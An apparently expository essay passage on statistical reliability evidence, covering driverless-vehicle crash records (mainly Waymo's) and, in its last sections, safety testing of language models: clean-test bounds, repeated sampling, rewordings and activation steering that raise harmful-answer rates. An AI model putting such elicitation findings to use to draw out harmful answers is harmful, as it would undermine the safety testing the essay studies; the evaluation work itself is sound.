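| 1 | 89.5% |
| 69 million | 92.0% |
| 420 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 85% |
| 100 billion | 0.03% |

The small drop after one mile occurs because the worst-case prior assigns 5% probability to an old version that fails on every mile, paired with a new version that meets the target. The old version's first mile without a failure rules out that pair, which lowers the probability that the new version meets the target.

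Under unconditional improvement, the worst-case confidence tends to 95% as the old record grows. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove that in this limit it follows the ordinary formula for a single system, with φ in place of θ. An endless clean record for the old version is therefore exactly equivalent to a prior confidence of φ in the new one. If φ is 80%, the new version still has to drive 144 million miles.

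Few updates to a learned system clearly qualify for the stronger claim. Adding a monitor to an unchanged network qualifies if the monitor can only prevent accidents, but retraining the network under an unchanged monitor does not, because retraining changes the mistakes the monitor has to catch.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the expected failure probability is just as sensitive to what the assessor believes about the old system. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. The replacement's worst-case expected failure probability is 11% before testing. A thousand failure-free tests reduce it to 1.04 in 1,000, but no number of tests can bring it below 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the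 old system a 50% chance of being fault-free, they must be at least 40% confident that both systems are fault-free. This removes the limit, and 10,000 failure-free tests reduce the worst-case figure to 3.7 in 100,000.

They also reject reusing the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, which looks cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one case the old system's average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the reused prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000, whereas the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. If the old system is very bad, the new one can be no worse and still be moderately bad. A moderately bad system is much more likely than a very bad one to pass the tests, so testing removes less doubt than the reused prior implies.

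### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies these ideas to a vehicle that stays in one city while the season changes. Its framework is meant to give the old evidence partial weight, but it has no explicit weighting factor. Each failure-free scenario, a short episode of driving, enters the likelihood once, and the discount on winter driving comes from the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

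In their example, the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000 scenarios and the claimed rate is 1 in 1,000. The assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle meets the target in each season. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle does no worse in summer than in winter. They report a worst-case confidence of 84.4% after 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter evidence, and about 89.9% when 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are added. By their estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer scenarios.

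The two confidence figures are too high to be worst cases. One prior that satisfies every stated belief gives 82.7% without the winter evidence and 84.7% with it. It assigns 70% to a vehicle on target in both seasons and 10% to each of three others: one just above the bound in both seasons, one perfect in winter but just above the bound in summer, and one that always fails in winter but is on target in summer. Under this prior, 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 160 summer ones, so the case for partial credit holds. But confidence would start to fall after about 2,200 winter scenarios.

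The weather data might justify the stronger claim. If each kind of scenario is as risky in summer as in winter, and summer has fewer of the riskier kinds, then summer is safer whatever the exact risks are. An endless winter record and 200 summer scenarios would then support 91.5%. This depends on the engineers knowing which scenarios are hard for this particular vehicle. Littlewood and colleagues recall that the Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no harder on it.

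### What updates do in practice

Developers can reasonably defend pooling miles across software versions, because they usually change software to remove faults they have found. The current version should therefore be better than its predecessors, and the pooled record should understate its safety. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, supports this. Waymo's vehicles had been hitting certain kinds of barrier, and the company updated the software in all its vehicles between November 7 and December 26, 2024. A crash rate that pools all versions still includes the collisions from before the update.

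A second recall, by contrast, covers more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles that could drive past stopped school buses. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, it applies to software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release, and the starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes software that prioritized getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo had replaced it in all affected vehicles by November 17. The company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If the August update did introduce the fault, miles driven before it were no evidence of how the new release would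 treat a school bus.

A change of place can expose an existing fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* concerns construction zones on freeways, which city driving cannot test. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, 2026, with software that recognises such zones better.

Pooling may thus be cautious on average but still fail after a bad update, when an assessor most needs a warning. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about extrapolating from a falling rate of interventions by human safety drivers. The trend may be real, but it does not show that the latest update continued it, and a forecast based on it will not change until the new version starts to fail.

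Small doubts also accumulate over many updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the vehicle worse, the assessor can be 99% confident that the current release is no worse than the previous one, but can guarantee only 80% confidence in a comparison with the release twenty updates back. According to the table, 69 million failure-free miles reduce the new miles needed by 60 million in the first case and 17 million in the second. The value of past miles therefore depends on how recent they are, which a pooled total doesn't show.

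### Measuring how often updates make things worse

The argument therefore depends mostly on the value of φ, and assessors need data to estimate it. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% would be a cautious figure for a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they do harm. That figure is too cautious to help in the vehicle example, because after 69 million failure-free miles with the old version, the new one would still need about 303 million, more than counting alone requires.

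A developer could instead use its own release history, comparing each version with the one before and counting how many were worse. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 20 updates is harmful, it would need about 60 updates, none of them harmful. To show that at most 1 in 100 is harmful, it would again need about 300.

The comparison has to use events common enough to count, and even injury crashes may be too rare. At Waymo's Los Angeles rate of 0.86 per million miles, a release that drives 5 million miles would have about four injury crashes, and a release with twice that rate would have about nine. A test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% would miss the doubling about half the time. Running both versions through the same simulated scenarios gives far more data, but it reveals only the kinds of failure that the scenarios contain.

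Recall reports could add public evidence if they said when each fault entered the software. The school bus recall gives a starting release, but the barrier recall covers every release before November 2024, so it doesn't show whether an update caused the problem. Developers could often find out by running archived releases in a simulation of the situation where the fault appeared.

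## Records with a few failures, and what automated vehicles have shown

Developers often release new software because the old version failed, and any fleet that drives far enough will have crashes, including some that no software could have prevented. An assessor then has to decide how much a failure should weaken a claim. In counting alone, the 95% bound is the value of p at which a record with so few failures would have only a 5% probability. For one failure in n trials, this means solving

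e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05,

which gives np = 4.74. The last column applies the bounds to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound on p | Miles needed to show a death rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.56 billion |

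The first death adds 160 million miles to the requirement, and each later death adds slightly less. An assessor who relies only on failure counts can therefore offset a few failures by waiting for more miles, provided the system stays the same.

### Starting the count again after a repair

Engineers normally repair safety-critical software after a failure. One common rule is to treat the repaired program as new and require it to pass the original test from the beginning. This rule gives the program no credit for its earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure, so it is not always conservative, as Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997.

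In their reactor example, the target is 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure under a uniform prior. Suppose the software fails once and the assessor assumes the repair made it neither better nor worse. The required total rises to 6,635 demands, including the failed one. If the failure came on demand 100, the repaired program has to pass another 6,535, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. If it came on demand 4,000, another 2,635 are enough, so repeating the test would be too strict.

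It seems wrong, though, that a program that has just failed should need a shorter test than an untried one. This can't happen if the requirement is a forecast, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will be free of failures. Meeting that requirement takes 4,553 demands if none fails, or 9,131 in total if one does. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the original test, 4,578 remain, which is more than an untried program needs. Littlewood and Wright preferred rules that never allow a shorter test after a failure, which gave them another reason to state requirements as forecasts.

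### One death under a conservative prior

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to records with failures because automated vehicles do crash. The likelihood of k failures in n miles is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

For one or more failures, this is zero at p = 0, rises to a peak at k/n and then falls. A failure is therefore evidence against very low failure rates as well as for higher ones, which changes the worst case. In the vehicle example, the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. After a record without deaths, the least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the target. After a death, it usually puts the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because a vehicle with that rate would almost never have had a fatal crash.

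The required distance then depends on this lowest possible rate, L. For 95% confidence that the death rate is below b after one death, it is

n ≈ [0.747 + ln(b/L)] / (b − L).

The table applies the formula to the human death rate. With no deaths, 69 million miles would be enough.

| Lowest death rate considered possible | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|
| 1 per 10 billion miles | 504 million |
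| 1 per trillion miles | 922 million |
| 1 per million billion miles | 1.56 billion |
| Zero | no distance is enough |

If L is zero, the prior may place the whole 90% on a vehicle that can never kill anyone. A single death rules that vehicle out and leaves only the other 10%, all of it on vehicles worse than human drivers. No later mileage can help, because the assessor has no belief left in a vehicle at least as safe as human drivers. Salako and Muhammad prove a similar result for forecasts. After any failure, the worst-case prior can place all of the belief in the lowest range at zero, where it no longer supports the forecast.

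An assessor can avoid this by specifying more of the prior. If the assessor assigns half of the 90% to death rates between a tenth of the target and the target, 767 million miles with one death are enough, even if the other half is all at zero.

Zhao and colleagues set L at one death per million billion miles, since even a perfect control system can't prevent every burst tyre or engine failure. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a national fleet with that rate would average one death about every 310 years. An assessor who could justify setting L at one death per 10 billion miles would need only a third of the distance.

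The effect is larger still with many deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, to support a claim that the vehicle is at least 20% safer than human drivers, a record with 43 deaths must cover 6.4 billion miles under a uniform prior and 78.9 billion under CBI. An assessor using CBI would therefore have to observe a death rate about a twentieth of the human rate before being 95% sure that the vehicle was at least 20% safer. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference between the two mileages as being in the interest of public safety. The difference comes from the assumption that a vehicle that meets its target might be almost perfect, which few assessors would still hold after dozens of deaths.

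They also compare these distances with RAND's 5 billion miles, but 43 deaths over that distance show only that the vehicle is better than human drivers, not that it is 20% better.

For the stronger claim that a vehicle is at least 62% safer than human drivers, one death raises the requirement to 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 3.88 billion under CBI. Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has one death after a long record without any, and blames bad luck. Under their assumptions, a company with 69 million miles before the death would need another 1.49 billion to restore its original claim. A company with a billion miles before the death could have claimed a much lower death rate, and restoring that claim would take about 16 billion miles.

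### Fatal crashes in Waymo's record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the 275 million miles without a death that the RAND study required. The company doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026, two of them before the end of June.

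In January 2025 in San Francisco, an empty Waymo was among several vehicles hit in a chain-reaction collision. Humanoid Liability calls it the first fatal crash involving a driverless vehicle with nobody inside. Waymo blamed human drivers, according to NBC Bay Area. In September 2025 in Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. Boing Boing (2025) reported that police were looking for the driver of that car, who had fled.

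Federal crash data do not record who was at fault, as NBC Bay Area points out, and much of the public account of the Tempe crash comes from Waymo. Reyes Law knows of no fatal crash in which a Waymo was found to have caused the death. The number of failures in the record therefore depends on the definition:

| Fatal crashes that count as failures | Number | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
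| Any that involved a Waymo | 2 | 2.32 |
| Those that began with a collision with a Waymo | 1 | 1.75 |
| Those that a Waymo caused | 0 | 1.10 |

The human benchmark has to use the same definition. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used police reports from the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In 222 billion miles of driving on roads other than freeways between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver.

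At the human rate, Waymo would have had six fatal crashes over its 271.3 million miles instead of two. The difference is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The upper bound of 2.32 is slightly above the human rate, so the record isn't quite enough to show with the usual 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

Comparing the bound of 1.10 with the same benchmark would be unfair, because it would excuse Waymo, but not human drivers, for crashes that others caused. A fair comparison needs the rate at which human drivers cause fatal crashes. According to Waymo, an average crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles. If that average held for fatal crashes and one driver were responsible for each, the human rate would be about 1.2 per 100 million miles, slightly above Waymo's bound. This estimate is rough, because pedestrians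 cause some fatal crashes and the average of 1.8 covers crashes of all kinds.

The definition matters even more to an assessor with a strong prior. For the earlier claim of a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles, a uniform prior gives 95% confidence if Waymo's record contains no failures and 57% if it contains two. CBI, with 90% prior confidence in the stronger target and Zhao and colleagues' lower limit, gives 99.4% with no failures and practically zero with two. Neither crash is good evidence of a fault in Waymo's software, so this near-zero worst-case confidence is misleading. An assessor who counts every involvement should not expect a rate near zero, because other people will keep crashing into the vehicles.

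The third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down. The June record covers neither the date of this crash nor Dallas.

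Waymo's record shows why an assessor should choose the end of the record in advance. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound falls below the human rate at 286 million miles. Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month, so it probably reached that distance in late July. Once Dallas and its miles are included, three fatal crashes require 352 million miles. An assessor who checked every week and stopped at the first favourable result would have declared success about two weeks before the third death. The 5% limit on false claims applies to one check at a planned distance, and repeated checks give a poor system more chances to pass. Waymo says that it publishes its methods beforehand and waits until it calculates that a significant result is possible.

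### Injuries and other common crashes

Less serious crashes provide much more data. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes instead of the 1,024 expected of human drivers, and three serious ones instead of 58. If the human figures are exact, uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between 79% and 85% for all injury crashes and between 85% and 99% for serious ones.

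Waymo's estimates of the reduction in injury crashes have barely changed as the record has grown. It reported reductions of 82% in injury crashes and 92% in serious-injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and 82% and 94% at 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). The additional miles have reduced the statistical uncertainty, but they can't correct a benchmark that is too high or too low.

Teoh and colleagues built a different benchmark. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial incidents to the federal government, such as a car scraping its underside on a parking lot entrance, while human drivers fail to report many crashes. To make the two sets of reports comparable, three researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

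Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles without a human driver, over 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for this reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

The reduction depends heavily on which vehicle hits the other. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for that figure includes zero. *Understanding AI's Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, using Waymo's reports. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Apart from cases where a Waymo had stopped in a bad place, the review found only four crashes in which responsibility was mixed or unclear.

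An automated vehicle can be partly to blame for a crash in which another vehicle hits it, or even one in which nothing touches it. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, just past an entrance ramp. A driver going around it struck a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet to the road below. No one hit the Waymo. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes without contact with its vehicle, because police data leave them out too. A fleet that caused many such crashes would look safer in this comparison than it was.

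The two studies differ most between cities. The table compares the rates per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data with those in Waymo's.

| City | Police-reportable crashes to 2024, Waymo and human drivers | Difference | Injury crashes to June 2026, Waymo and human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 and 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 and 6.71 | −90% |
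| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 and 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 and 3.25 | −84% |

The result for Austin in the first comparison is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it could easily be due to chance. In San Francisco, Waymo has its smallest clear advantage in one study and its largest in the other, mostly because the studies use different human benchmarks. Waymo puts the human injury crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27.

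Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Their benchmark is probably too low for San Francisco, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile. Waymo's benchmark could still be too high, since the national figure for unreported crashes may not fit the city. Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is about half of even the lower human benchmark.

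Waymo and human drivers divide their miles among the cities differently, but this hardly affects the overall result. Weighting the human rates in Teoh and colleagues' data by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

Other weaknesses are harder to correct. The researchers' judgements were subjective, and the descriptions they read came from the companies, often with details removed. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This may help explain the lower injury rate, but not the lower crash rate. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes the mileage needed. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer it, so Waymo's results are not a reliable guide to its competitors' rates.

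Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall after Waymo arrived, and that the favourable figures come from the company. It reports a 2.6% increase in injuries between 2023 and 2025, but its own counts, 2,896 and 2,907, differ by only 0.4%. City totals are also a poor test because Waymo drove only about 0.1% of the non-freeway miles in the San Francisco urban area in 2024, and even within the city its share was probably too small to have a visible effect. The objection about company data is stronger, because even the study by IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

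### Miles with a human at the wheel

Waymo also tests vehicles with a human driver ready to take over. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened under supervision, and the study left them out of the comparison. Supervised miles test the vehicle and the human together, because a dangerous mistake by the vehicle doesn't appear in the crash record if the human corrects it.

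Suppose a supervising driver prevents nine out of ten crashes that the vehicle would otherwise cause. After 275 million supervised miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate of the vehicle and driver together equals the human rate, and the bound for the vehicle alone is ten times that. Assessors seldom know how many crashes the driver prevents, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this changes as the vehicle improves. Drivers who rarely need to act may pay less attention and trust the vehicle too much.

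Counting the driver's interventions doesn't solve the problem, because a nervous driver takes over when there is no danger and a distracted one misses danger that happens to pass without a crash. Zhao and colleagues also warn that judging a company by its rate of interventions encourages it to reduce interventions rather than accidents. If the assessor wants to use interventions as evidence, engineers have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done without the driver.

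A supervisor can also cause a crash. In Atlanta in January 2026, a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. A supervised record can therefore be better or worse than the record the same vehicle would have alone.

Waymo's driverless vehicles can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the 271.3 million miles are a test of the vehicles and the remote staff together. If Waymo cut the staff, or the fleet grew faster than they could handle, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence about the changed system.

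### What the record has changed

The RAND study's estimates of how many years the driving would take are out of date. Its imagined fleet of 100 cars needed 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, but at its mid-2026 pace Waymo would need about 16 months. The record also shows that driving alone can establish a large advantage in injury crashes. This agrees with the study's calculations, which required far fewer miles for injuries than for deaths.

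The conclusion about deaths still holds. Waymo would have to record about 96 fatal crashes to measure their rate to within 20%. At two per 271.3 million miles, that would take 13 billion miles, or more than 60 years at the mid-2026 pace.

An assessor also can't assume that fatal crashes fell as much as serious crashes did. If they had also fallen by 95%, Waymo would have had 0.3 on average over its 271.3 million miles, with about a 4% chance of two or more. Waymo's two fatal crashes are too few to establish a different reduction, especially since other drivers played the main part in both. Simulations offer some evidence without waiting for deaths. When Waymo's researchers simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of those in which it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the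 software removes many causes of fatal crashes, but simulating human drivers' crashes doesn't test for new kinds that the software might cause.

The evidence also came after the decision to deploy. By the end of 2024, Waymo was operating in four cities and had driven 50 million driverless miles without a death. From that count alone, the upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes was 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate. Regulators who let the service expand had to rely on its record in less serious crashes and on their confidence in its design. They will be in the same position when another company launches a new driverless system, because Waymo's miles are not trials of that system.

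## What clean test results show about language models

A developer can test a language model on thousands of prompts in an afternoon, before the public uses it, whereas a driverless vehicle drives most of its miles after a regulator has let it onto public roads. But it is difficult to know how well those prompts represent the ones users will send. Popular models also answer so many messages that even very low failure rates matter.

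### Prompts, samples and tasks

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A trial can be a new prompt, another sampled answer to an old prompt, or a whole task with many steps, and a clean record puts an upper bound on a different failure rate in each case.

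Suppose that 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. A tester who samples 100 answers to each of 90 random prompts has a 40% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If the tester instead samples one answer to each of 9,000 random prompts, that chance is practically zero. The 9,000 answers to 90 prompts may therefore count as only 90 trials for estimating the average failure rate over all prompts, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.3% instead of 0.033%.

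Published results sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the report doesn't give the number that were harmful. If one bad response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

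When a model works as an agent, the natural unit for counting failures is the task. An agent that fails on 1 in 10,000 steps will fail on about 2% of 200-step tasks, if the steps are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats tasks as independent trials, but excludes agents whose memory or tools carry over from one task to the next.

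### What 520 clean prompts are worth

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest test set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which gives a bound of 0.14%. Both bounds assume independent prompts, although many test prompts are variations on a few templates. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

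A developer may also want to know whether a new model is safer than an older one. Let p1 be the failure rate of a riskier model and p0 that of a safer one. They pass n prompts with probabilities (1 − p1)^n and (1 − p0)^n, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by

[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n.

If one model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and another on 1 in 2,000, the riskier model passes 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time and the safer one 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the model being tested was equally likely to be either one would, after a clean result, lower the probability that it is the riskier model only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

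As in conservative Bayesian inference, dividing the odds by k takes about ln k / (p1 − p0) clean prompts when failure rates are small. In this example, halving the odds takes 1,386 prompts, and dividing them by 100 takes 9,204. Kaur derives the 9,204 figure for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. If both failure rates were ten times lower, the regulator would need about 92,000 prompts.

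Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the most that the test can change the odds. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 trials and counts a result as informative only if it at least halves the odds. If the riskier model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean test can't show convincingly that the rate is half as high. Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

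The threshold depends on the assumed budget. Ten million test prompts would lower it a hundredfold. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so ten million prompts would be less than 0.4% of one day's traffic. A large company could probably afford to run that many if the answers were short. Writing ten million prompts that differ enough to count as independent would be much harder, and no company could run that many expert attacks.

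However, a failed expert attack can provide far more evidence than a clean prompt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts do in the example above. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns together would provide less evidence than that one. Developers can learn how often a method works against unsafe models by trying it on a model known to give the harmful output, but they seldom publish the result.

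### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur finds that how common a harm is determines whether one observed failure is more informative than any number of clean results. Critics of safety tests often assume that it always is. The table shows how the odds of the riskier model change after 520 prompts when the safer model fails half as often.

| Riskier model's failure rate | No failures multiply the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
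|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When harms are rare, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds in favor of the riskier model. The two results are equally strong evidence when the rate of harm is about 1.3 in 1,000, and at higher rates the clean result is stronger evidence.

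This finding is less surprising than it sounds, because a riskier model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would fail about five times in 520 prompts. Even a result with one failure therefore favours the safer model, and a clean result favours it more strongly. The two results favour different models, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when the riskier model's failure rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. This comparison concerns only how often a model fails. One confirmed instance of a particular harmful output is enough to show that the model can produce it.

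### From a bound to a number of events

A bound of 1 in 1,000 sounds reassuring until it is multiplied by the number of uses.

| Clean prompts | 95% upper bound | Expected failures in a million uses, at most | In a billion uses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |

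At ChatGPT's reported volume, a failure rate of 1 in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day. Inferring that the expected number is at most one a day would take about 7.5 billion clean trials.

These figures apply to uses that resemble the test, and most people don't ask for help with a crime. If 1 message in 1,000 is the kind of request that the test contains, a billion messages include a million such requests. A bound of 1 in 1,000 then allows up to 1,000 harmful answers to them, instead of the million it would allow if every message were such a request. The developer then also needs evidence about how common these requests are and how often the model gives harmful answers to ordinary ones.

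### What repeated sampling finds

Many safety tests record only one answer to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around a model's training. They first recorded each model's "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

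| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increase shows that a single harmless answer is weak evidence of what a persistent user could obtain. The 74% is the share of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of its answers that were harmful. With enough samples per request, the share of requests would approach 100% for any model that has some chance of failing on each of them.

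Another program judged the answers, and at this scale even a small error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. An error rate that high is unlikely, because 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B had no flags. If the judge was equally accurate for every model, false alarms could explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

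The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Even a million samples of one prompt without a harmful answer may therefore be weak evidence that the model will respond safely to a rewording.

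Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 90 prompts and compared the results from 3 answers per prompt with those from 100. For every model, fewer prompts remained free of failures with 100 answers. The larger sample also revealed failures in many risk categories that had looked safe with 3.

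In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) goes too far in concluding that shallow testing "substantially underestimates operational risk". One random answer to each prompt gives an estimate of the average failure rate that is noisy but not too low on average. A short test does underestimate the number of prompts that can ever produce a failure.

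Broadwater also predicts incidents by multiplying failure rates by volume, and the results depend heavily on the definition of failure. Per 100,000 answers to prompts like these, Gemma 3N would give 5,361 harmful answers and GPT-OSS-20B would give 1,262, a ratio of about four. Counting failures to refuse as well raises the ratio to eleven. Including gibberish, which GPT-OSS-20B produces more often, lowers it to two and a half.

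### Sampling from a less safe model

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rates that are too low to count directly. Each needs an assumption that plain counting does not.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives x and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

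For example, suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer in 1 of every 100,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it in 10% of samples. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, that answer appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 1/10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000, although 500 samples from the original would almost certainly contain no failures.

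The method assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful answer once in 1,000 times, which the unsafe version gives only once in 100,000. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, that answer never appears and the estimated failure rate is about a hundred times too low. In the remaining runs, it appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 20%. These rare high estimates make the average correct, although almost every individual estimate is badly wrong.

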